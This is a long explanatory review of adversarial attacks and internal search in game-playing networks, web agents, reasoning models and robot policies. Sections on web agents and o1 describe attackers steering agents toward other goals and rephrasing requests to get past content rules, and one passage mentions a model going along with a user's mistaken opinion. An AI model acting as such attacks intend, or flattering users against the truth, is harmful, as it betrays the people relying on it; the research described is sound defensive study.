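The first opponent exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in succession. In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo passed too early and lost 247 times. After KataGo's final move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

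A little search removed this error. The opponent's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. A version of the opponent that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16. At 32 visits, the attack no longer worked. This is probably because the search scores a finished game by the rules, not with the value network. Once the tree includes the opponent's answering pass, it contains the true result.

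The group then stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and trained a new opponent against it. The new opponent wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning exceeded 90% before move 10. At move 20, the opponent began a small group that looked certain to be captured. KataGo's stones formed a ring around this group, and from move 74 the opponent used the group to help trap them. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with moves that, according to the team's Go expert, even someone with only a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring.

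| KataGo's visits per move | Passing restricted? | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 50 games, but the overall decline from about 97% is too large to be due to chance.

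The opponent plays badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it earned a beginner's rank on a public Go server after more than 2,300 games. Its method also works for people. The team's Go expert learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo's moves also showed the error, because it left the ring undefended when it could still have saved the ring.

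### Why looking ahead helped only partly

More search might have improved KataGo's results only by leading it to form fewer rings, without improving how it judged them. Wang and colleagues therefore examined individual positions. Their Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost, at about 1,600 visits per move, to an earlier version of the opponent, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. They then reran the search from these positions with more visits. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

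The network was the same throughout, so the search itself corrected most of these errors. But the opponent adapted when trained against deeper search, winning in ways that took longer to unfold. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it in games where KataGo used about 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves after in games that the fully trained opponent won against ten million visits.

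Two extra moves matter because each one multiplies the number of continuations. If three moves were worth considering at every turn, there would be 729 sequences of six moves and 6,561 sequences of eight. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

The length of the sequences alone probably doesn't explain this last result, because a billion visits would be enough to check every sequence of eight moves with 13 options per turn. But the search spends most of its visits on moves that get a high probability from the policy network and a high score from the value network, so an error in either network can keep the search from reaching the continuation that would reveal the error.

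The error also carries over from one position to the next. Until the capture, nearly every position the search examines still contains the ring, and the value network misjudges it each time. Suppose the tree holds 1,000 positions after a losing move. Ten of them show the capture and count as 0, while the other 990 get a value of 0.99. The average is still 0.98, higher than the 0.97 of the defensive move in the earlier example. Many of the network's errors would cancel in the average if they were unrelated, as random changes to 10,000 pixels mostly cancel in an image classifier, but here they are all overestimates. The average falls only when the search finds the capture and concentrates on the moves that lead to it, which would also explain why KataGo's confidence collapses so suddenly.

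To find out what the network was responding to, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. This hardly changed the score, and it didn't change the best next moves or the fate of any group. Yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two boards very differently when run without search.

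The network's activations for the two boards were similar in the earlier layers. At layer 26, a few channels (grids of units that cover the whole board) differed strongly. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a version trained further on ring positions. These channels showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone. The researchers warn that the channels may reflect the error rather than cause it.

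David Wu hypothesizes that information about liberties travels around the ring as it passes through the network's layers, and that the network can't detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate a group that is about to be captured as safe. The activations fit this hypothesis, but the comparison didn't test whether the network counts liberties more than once.

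The error is already in the network before the search begins. KataGo searches and still makes confident errors that a beginner could avoid, so such an error doesn't show that a system lacks search. Search can correct the network's evaluation when it reaches a position where the outcome is clear, such as a finished game or a captured group. Until then, it relies on the network's scores, including any mistakes in them.

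### Training KataGo on rings

If KataGo misjudges rings because they almost never occur in its self-play, training on them should help. In December 2022, David Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won only 5.9% of its games against a new KataGo network without search, and none of 400 with search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

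Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. Another was nine rounds of alternately training KataGo to resist the latest opponent and training the opponent to beat the latest KataGo. They then trained new opponents against the defended systems. The table shows how often the strongest of these opponents won.

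| Version of KataGo | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Official network, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| Official network, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% |

The May 2024 network had trained on rings for longer than the December one but lost more often. The two networks faced different opponents, so this doesn't show that the extra training made the May network worse. In the nine-round contest, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each training opponent. The next opponent then found a new variation, such as a different size of ring or a different group inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one didn't carry over reliably to the next.

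The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it passes information mainly between neighbouring points. David Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of games to an opponent that won with rings. The program was weaker than KataGo, and the researchers estimate that it needed 32,768 visits to match top human players. A much deeper transformer might do better, but the convolutional design is not the only cause. The researchers suspect that self-play is another, because a program that only plays itself may explore few unusual positions.

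Search removed some of the new errors. One opponent beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. In the sample game, KataGo loses by filling its own group's last liberty, which lets the opponent capture the group on the next move. A modest search should find that capture, just as it found the answering pass.

Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly KataGo's win rate rose with extra visits, both against an attacker and against a copy of KataGo with a fixed number of visits. With more search, every defended version's win rate rose much more slowly against the strongest ring attackers than against the copy.

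### A web agent with a sound or corrupted evaluator

Retraining KataGo changes its policy and value networks together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the errors. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) separated the two in web agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on websites. They created 200 tasks on shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, in which an attacker who controls a small part of a page tries to make the agent pursue a different goal.

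At each step, the language model proposes three possible actions, a value function scores them, and the agent takes the one with the best score. The researchers could show the attacker's material to the proposing model, the value function or both.

| Agent | Attacker's material reaches | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | Proposing model | 31% |
| With search | Proposing model only | 26% |
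| With search | Proposing model and value function | 38% |
| With search | Value function only | 8% |

Search prevented some of the errors when the evaluator was sound, but when it was corrupted, the agent did worse than it had without search. The 8% is especially informative because the proposing model was working normally in those tests. The search obtained several actions from the model, including some it would seldom have taken on its own, and the corrupted value function then selected a harmful one. Search can therefore introduce errors as well as inherit them, because it gives a bad evaluator more actions to choose from.

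The differences are fairly small. If each figure covers all 200 tasks, the sound evaluator prevented about 10 successful attacks and the corrupted one allowed about 14 more. The search was also only one step deep, so the agent had little chance to discover a mistake by following its consequences. KataGo, by contrast, can look many moves ahead and eventually finds some of its evaluator's errors.

### More computation in reasoning models

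Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more steps. This extra computation isn't necessarily search, because no outside procedure forces the model to compare solutions. It may compare several in its intermediate text or work through just one. Results from these models are therefore better evidence about the value of extra computation than about the value of search.

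Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Attacks usually succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic or answering a question from a web page, the success rate often fell towards zero. In some tests it rose at first, probably because a model needs enough computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

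The researchers also tested a version of o1 that accepts images. More reasoning made it more accurate on ImageNet-A, the collection of photographs that had misled an older classifier, and on adversarially altered pictures. Accuracy also rose on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain was a general improvement in recognition.

In another test, forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules while it used one of five levels of computation. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three middle levels differed little (15.6 to 16.8). Prompts that had succeeded at one level worked 36% of the time when the testers tried them at the lowest level, and 19% at the highest.

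Extra reasoning gave little protection when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules. An automated attacker could often rephrase a question so that answering it no longer clearly broke them, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the scoring standard and the model's own rules. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a standard more carefully, but it doesn't replace the standard. As with KataGo, the extra computation relies on a judgement that may be wrong, though the comparison is loose because an unclear rule differs from a mistaken evaluator.

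OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, so these figures are evidence that extra reasoning can help, but weaker evidence of how much it helps today.

### Is a misjudged Go position a failure of perception?

KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, along with liberty counts computed by an ordinary program. Its input therefore contains all the information about the ring, whereas a photograph of a dark cat may lack the details needed to identify the cat.

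If perception also includes recognising what kind of situation the input shows, the ring is a better candidate. The value network evaluates a board in one pass, without comparing moves, much as the pet app labels a photograph "dog". The single-stone test also resembles the cue experiments on image classifiers, because changing one feature that should hardly matter changed the network's evaluation.

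Tseng and colleagues conclude that current Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes. That may be too strong, because some channels in KataGo's network respond differently when the ring is closed. The network therefore registers some effect of the ring, even if it has no general concept of one. If David Wu's hypothesis is right, the network uses a counting method that works for almost every group but fails when a group loops back on itself, which is not a narrow filter in the usual sense.

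For the purpose of separating perception from search, the value network's error counts as an error of perception, in a broad sense that includes forecasts. Whether a group will survive depends on moves that nobody has played yet, and people often settle the question by reading ahead. But the network's task is to forecast the answer from the present board, without reading ahead.

The policy network is harder to classify. Like the value network, it responds to the board in one pass, but its output decides which moves the search considers, so a poor policy is partly a fault in the search. The published experiments on KataGo don't establish how much of the ring error comes from each network. One way to find out would be to correct the value network's evaluation of rings while leaving the policy network and the search procedure unchanged. If KataGo then saved its stones, the value network would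 be the main cause of the error. If it still missed the saving move, the policy network would also be a cause.

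## Can a network search internally and still give the wrong answer?

KataGo's search is a program that people wrote around the network, so we know it takes place. Internal search is harder to establish because researchers can examine only a large set of activations that nobody designed. They have looked for it in a network that solves box-pushing puzzles and in one that plays chess, both running without a search program. In the chess network, they found thousands of positions where the right move ranked first partway through the computation but the final output was a wrong move.

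### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. Given the activations g at one place in the network, the probe computes a score w_k · g for each possible answer k, using weights w_k learned from labelled examples, and picks the answer with the highest score. A probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can do little to work out an answer that the activations don't already contain. As a check, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained network, and compare the accuracy.

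A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. (Classifiers that answer by texture while their later layers encode shape are an example.) To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose p is a probe's list of weights for "this box will go up" and h is the current activations. The smallest change that raises the score h · p to a chosen level α is

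h' = h + p × (α − h · p) / (p · p).

With h = (1, 1) and p = (3, 4), the score is 7. To raise it to 12, we add 5/25 of p, or (0.6, 0.8), to h, which makes h (1.6, 1.8). If the network relies on the same information as the probe, the box should now go up.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with its activations on a second input. For example, researchers run a chess network on a position and on a copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They then rerun the original position, but substitute the activations from the altered copy at one square and one layer. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the move depended on information stored there. Ablation is a cruder method in which researchers set an activation or a connection to zero.

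The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, feeds an intermediate layer's activations straight into the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a provisional answer for each layer. The network never uses these answers, and a layer may hold information in a form that the output stage can't decode, so a bad provisional answer is only weak evidence that the layer lacks a good one.

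### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play the game by rewarding it for progress. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries activations over from one move to the next. It has no search program or explicit model of the game. Even so, it solved more levels when it received the same picture several times before it had to act. Researchers call these repetitions thinking steps. The improvement suggests that the network plans, but it could have another cause.

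In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this kind. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, their probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the activations for its own square and had just 160 adjustable numbers, but the probes did far better than ones that received the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths, often from a box to a particular target.

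The group then tracked how these paths developed. Several grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network began building a short route that didn't work, then dropped it and built a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this process to a parallel search from both ends. They base that comparison on individual examples, but they also found that they could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by changing the activations to insert it.

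In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a set of hard levels that an agent can't solve greedily. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they changed the activations so that the probe predicted another direction, the box took that direction in 49% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82% of cases. A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, but changing its prediction altered the agent's behaviour in only 7% of cases. The agent's behaviour therefore appears to depend on the network's plan for the boxes, while much of what the network encodes about the agent's own path has little effect.

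The network's plan for the boxes became longer and more accurate during extra thinking steps, and six of these steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels where placing the first box may block the rest, the network pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no extra thinking steps, but not when it had them. The network had also learned to gain time by walking in circles before an irreversible push, and its plans changed 60% faster while it did so. The premature push therefore shows one way a network that plans can still make a wrong move, which is to act before the planning has finished.

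Taufeeque and colleagues also got most of the network to work on larger puzzles. Its last stage accepts only grids of the training size, 10 by 10 squares including the outer wall, so they replaced it with probes that turned the internal plan into moves. The modified network solved a 13-by-17 level. A network that had only learned responses to familiar layouts would be unlikely to transfer this well, although one that applied a local rule at every square might.

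A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026; first version 2025), proposed such a rule as the mechanism. Some of the network's channels store the direction in which a box on a given square should go. Their connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. At an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.

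### Does the Sokoban network search?

Bush and colleagues conclude that the network plans. Taufeeque and colleagues agree that it has a plan and acts on it, but they conclude, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. They define search much as Hubinger and colleagues do, and they found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan. The levels that gained most from thinking time also weren't the ones where a standard search program has to examine the most positions.

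Most of the disagreement is about definitions. Both groups found that the network starts on one plan and replaces it with another. Bush and colleagues count dropping a route that doesn't work as a form of evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for competing plans that exist at the same time and a comparison of their values. Their failure to find these is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because the network may use a measure of value that their probe didn't test for.

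Bush and colleagues also ran a behavioural test, which doesn't depend on what a probe can detect. They used handmade levels with corridors of different lengths, and the agent needed more thinking steps when a longer corridor required a longer plan. A fixed response to "box in a corridor" should take the same time for any length, so the result suggests that the agent builds its plan piece by piece. But the result doesn't favour search over a simpler step-by-step process. The network's layers pass information mainly between neighbouring squares, so a signal needs more passes to cover a longer corridor whether or not the network compares alternatives.

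### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Like KataGo, it normally runs inside a Monte Carlo tree search. Its network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its policy head and value head serve the same functions as KataGo's policy and value networks. The policy head plays strong chess without external search.

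Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the policy depends on moves that haven't happened yet. They used puzzles with one clearly best line: the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Three tests gave consistent results:

- **Patching.** Changing the activations at the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the first move. In the later layers, the effect shifted to the square where the first move lands.
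- **Ablation.** Attention heads carry information between squares, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair. In one head, removing the single entry that links the third move's square to the first move's square had an outsized effect.
- **Probes.** A probe could predict the third move from the network's activations, with up to 90% accuracy in a later repetition of the test.

These results show that a likely later move affects the choice of the first. They don't show whether the network plans or matches patterns. Strong players recognise many sacrifices at a glance, and a network trained on a vast number of games might recognise a whole combination in the same way, including the square where it ends. Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play at a time and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior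 of chess neural networks*, reported some evidence that the network considers alternative lines, and found traces of moves up to seven ahead. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. "Look-ahead" is a safer term than "search" for what the network does, since search also requires scoring the alternatives.

### A checkmate that disappears in the last two layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the logit lens to the same network. They let the provisional policies of the different layers play against one another and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a higher number means a stronger player. The policy after layer 5 scored 993, the one after layer 10 scored 1,082 and the one after layer 13 scored 1,670. The full network scored 2,268. (The numbering starts at 0, so layer 13 is the last but one.)

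The full network plays much better than its earlier layers, but it sometimes discards a correct move that one of them preferred. In one puzzle, capturing on f1 with the queen forces checkmate on the next move, but the network's final choice was to retreat the queen to c8, leading to a losing position.

| Provisional policy after | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
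| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final layer | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call such positions "forgotten puzzles". The term suggests that the network had worked out the answer, but the 45.7% at layer 0 does not show that. At that layer, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, so the first layer seems to favour capturing with the queen, and one of those captures happens to be right. By layer 12, the other three have fallen to a combined 6% or so, which means that something in the layers between had separated the winning capture from the losing ones.

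### How the 8,648 puzzles were chosen

The researchers started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept those that met all of these conditions:

1. The solution is at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply. Puzzles with an immediate checkmate are excluded.
2. A weaker network gives the right first move a probability below 5%, so the move isn't obvious.
3. The weaker network gives the opponent's reply more than 70%, so the line is forcing.
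4. The right first move leads at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.
5. Once the right moves so far are on the board, the full network gives each of the player's remaining moves more than 50%.

This left 8,648 puzzles. With the first three conditions, and a correct final answer in place of the last two, there were 23,601.

The fifth condition matters most for interpreting the results, because it selects only positions that the network can finish correctly once it is given the first move. The later findings about look-ahead therefore apply only to errors in such positions, and can't show what share of all the network's errors conceal a right answer.

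Some puzzles meet the fourth condition by chance. It requires only that the right move ranked first at any one of many readouts, and the early readouts favour captures and checks. In these puzzles, 78% of the right first moves are captures and 77% are checks, so a crude preference for such moves will often pick the right one.

Forgotten puzzles are a minority of all puzzles. In a separate collection of 10,000, the network solved 88.6%, and the published percentages imply that about 450 of its failures were forgotten solutions. Positions from ordinary games would probably contain fewer, because puzzle collections favour surprising moves. Forgotten solutions also appeared in several other Leela networks, but the researchers investigated the causes in only one network.

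### Was look-ahead still working?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. Patching requires a suitable small change to the position and no overlap between the relevant squares, which left 5,597 positions. They measured how much each patch reduced the right move's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else. In 85.9% of the positions, patching the third move's square caused a larger reduction than 95% of patches at random squares. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, removing the one attention entry that links the two squares cut the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

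The signals of look-ahead are clearly present, but the right move might still have led for another reason, such as a tendency to favor captures. To test this, the researchers took puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led at layer 13, and removed the attention entry that carries information back from the third move. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead removed all the other 4,095 entries in that head. Removing both the original entry and the corresponding one in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

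The researchers treat these percentages as lower bounds, since the information can travel by other routes. That seems fair, but the bounds apply to only part of the collection. The right move was still the network's top choice at layer 13 in 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles, and the researchers confirmed look-ahead in 2,068 of those. So there is strong evidence for hundreds of puzzles, and suggestive evidence for the rest, that the network computed the solution by looking ahead and then discarded it.

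### The value head's preference

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. The researchers obtained the two estimates by making each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, so they did the first step of looking ahead themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that one part of the network had computed the right answer and another part failed to use it.

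On the puzzle position itself, the value head estimated, on average, a 21.6% chance of a win, a 42.1% chance of a draw and a 36.3% chance of a loss. After the right move, its estimate for a win rose to 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the two heads therefore don't contradict each other on the same input.

The result shows where the fault is. KataGo misjudges a ring of stones even after the losing move, so its search repeats the same error. Leela's value head is usually right once the winning move is on the board, so a little external search should find that move. The table shows how often the complete engine played the right first move in forgotten puzzles. In the second version, the researchers replaced the final policy with the provisional one from layer 13.

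| Positions searched | Final policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The 0% follows from the way the puzzles were chosen. The comparison at eight positions is more informative, and it shows that the last layer makes the search noticeably less efficient. The last layer has the opposite effect on the puzzles that the network solves. Without search, the layer 13 policy finds the move in only 76.7% of those puzzles, so removing the last layer would do more harm than good overall.

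The training objective did not cause these errors either. Leela's policy head learns to match how often the search visits each move. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

### A learned preference for safe play

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that is neither a capture nor a check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers apply a general preference for safety, which works in most positions but is wrong in these.

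To measure it, they used the formulas of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, for features such as king safety and threats. If move m changes a feature by Δc_m and a layer gives that move the probability π(m), the layer's preference for the feature is

Δc = Σ_m π(m) × Δc_m.

Suppose a quiet move improves the king's safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 30. A layer that gives the quiet move a probability of 60% and the sacrifice 40% has a preference for king safety of 12 − 12 = 0. At 80% and 20%, the preference is 16 − 6 = 10. In ordinary games, the early and middle layers gave more weight to moves that create threats, and the last layers shifted towards moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats.

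The researchers then worked out which change in the activations would increase this preference most, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. With this setting, the network solved 519 more of the 10,000 puzzles in the general collection, but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that also appear in the general collection. Pushing the activations in random directions had much less effect.

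This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the network had a finished solution each time it made one. In the general collection, the same setting solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had ever solved, even though those had no earlier solution to recover. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, so any push towards aggression will find some of them. But in that collection the setting recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, nearly twice the rate. The difference is roughly what one would expect if an earlier layer's work made some solutions easier to recover.

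Sandmann and colleagues also asked whether the push only made captures, checks and sacrifices more likely. Features closely tied to such moves tended to work better, but this explained only part of the effect. The feature for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction based on that tie by more than any other feature did. They can't yet explain step by step how the last layer applies the preference.

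The preference for safety resembles a specialised routine that is right on average. The chess network has both such routines and look-ahead, and its output depends on how they combine.

### How confident were the wrong moves?

The network was not very confident in its wrong answers compared with the pet app's 95%. In the six forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues describe in detail, it gave the wrong move a probability between 29% and 64%. In one of these, the wrong move received 36.1% and the right move 36.0%. Across all 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the right move was 15.9%, compared with 79.5% in the solved puzzles. A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so 15.9% is several times what the right move would receive if every move were equally likely.

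In most of these errors, then, the network still gives the right answer a noticeable share of the probability. They show that a network can look ahead and still be wrong. This collection offers little evidence on whether a network can look ahead successfully, discard the result and be 95% sure of something else. The policy head's probabilities also mean something different from the pet app's, because they predict how a search would divide its visits.

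### Planning inside language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can prepare further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

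This is a causal test like those in Sokoban and chess, but here two candidates for the same place were active at once, which was hard to find in those games. It is less clear how the model chooses between them, so the experiment shows planning with alternatives but not a full search.

The ability to plan also varies between models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, handled the same kind of rhyming task without choosing the rhyme in advance. On programming problems, it planned in some cases and improvised in other, very similar ones. Planning by one model on one task is therefore weak evidence that a different model will plan, or that the same model will plan on a different task.

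Language models can also lose right answers in their late layers, and Sandmann and colleagues cite two examples. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2024), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models a series of wrongly answered examples and found that intermediate layers still favoured the correct answer while the late layers copied the error. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026) describes a similar late change when a model goes along with a user's mistaken opinion. In both cases the model could have simply recalled the right answer, so the late layers did not necessarily override the result of planning. Nobody has yet shown that a language model solves a mathematical problem by internal search and then discards the solution.

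### Is a wrong answer evidence that there was no search?

A wrong answer can be weak evidence that a network doesn't look ahead. Suppose a chess network with look-ahead fails on 11% of a set of puzzles, which is about Leela's rate, and one without it would fail on 55%. A single failure then multiplies the odds that a network lacks look-ahead by five. Each success roughly halves those odds, so three successes on similar puzzles more than cancel the failure. If someone chose the puzzle because it defeats both kinds of network, the failure is no evidence at all.

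A wrong answer doesn't prove that a network isn't searching, because the error has at least three other possible explanations. The search may have stopped too early, as in the Sokoban network's premature push. It may have relied on an inaccurate evaluator, as KataGo's does. Or a later stage of the network may have overridden a good result, as in at least some of Leela's forgotten puzzles. The move on the board looks the same in every case, so researchers could tell the explanations apart in each of these systems only by giving the system more time, changing its activations or examining its intermediate computations.

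The chess result is nearly a full counterexample to inferring a lack of search from confident errors. But in the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues confirmed only that the network looks ahead along the winning line, not that it compares several lines by their value, and its wrong moves were seldom confident. Still, anyone who had judged the network by those moves alone would have concluded that it couldn't find a checkmate two moves away, even though at layer 12 it had given the winning capture a probability of 88%.

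## When a robot policy fails on an altered scene, is perception or action planning at fault?

A robot has to work out from camera images where things are before it can act, whereas a Go or chess program receives the exact position of every piece. When the robot fails, it may have misjudged the scene or chosen the wrong movement, and either error can make the gripper miss the object.

A policy is the part of a robot's software that chooses its next movement. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. These networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and output movements of an arm and its gripper. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. One VLA, π0.5, has three main parts. A visual encoder turns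 each image into a list of feature vectors, a vision-language model combines these with the instruction, and an action expert produces the next movements.

Skilled action by such a model does not establish that it searches, meaning that it compares alternative actions before choosing one. The model is trained to reproduce demonstrated movements, and the human demonstrator may have done any comparing. π0.5's action expert turns random noise into a sequence of movements in ten small steps, but these steps refine a single sequence and never score alternatives. *FLARE* (2026) describes modern VLAs as policies without memory, which choose movements from the current image and the instruction. Such a policy could complete a long task through a chain of learned responses, though it might also search internally.

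### Seven ways to alter a scene

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, on which the best VLAs succeed more than 95% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models after changing one of seven things:

- the camera viewpoint (up to twice as far away, swung around the scene, or tilted by 2 to 10 degrees)
- the arm's starting position
- the wording of the instruction
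- the lighting
- the textures of the background and table
- the image quality, by adding blur or fog
- the layout, by adding objects or moving the target

The table shows success rates for three of the models. The first two share a design, but one has a camera on the robot's wrist as well as the fixed camera pointed at the scene.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
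| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Starting position | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% |
| Instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% |
| Layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

Changes to the viewpoint and the starting position hurt performance the most, but probably for different reasons. The model without a wrist camera did far worse from new viewpoints but slightly better from new starting positions.

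Further training on more than 20,000 varied recordings raised one model's success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with new viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting positions. Learning to cope with new views therefore did little to help an arm that started in an unfamiliar pose. These results don't show that starting positions are harder to learn, because the recordings included new camera angles, 5 degrees away from the test angles, but no new starting positions.

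### Does the model read the instruction?

Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, but two other tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that this was not because VLAs understand language well. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that involve fetching one particular object, and they report a significant drop only on the longest tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task, for example by fetching the alphabet soup when the instruction named the butter.

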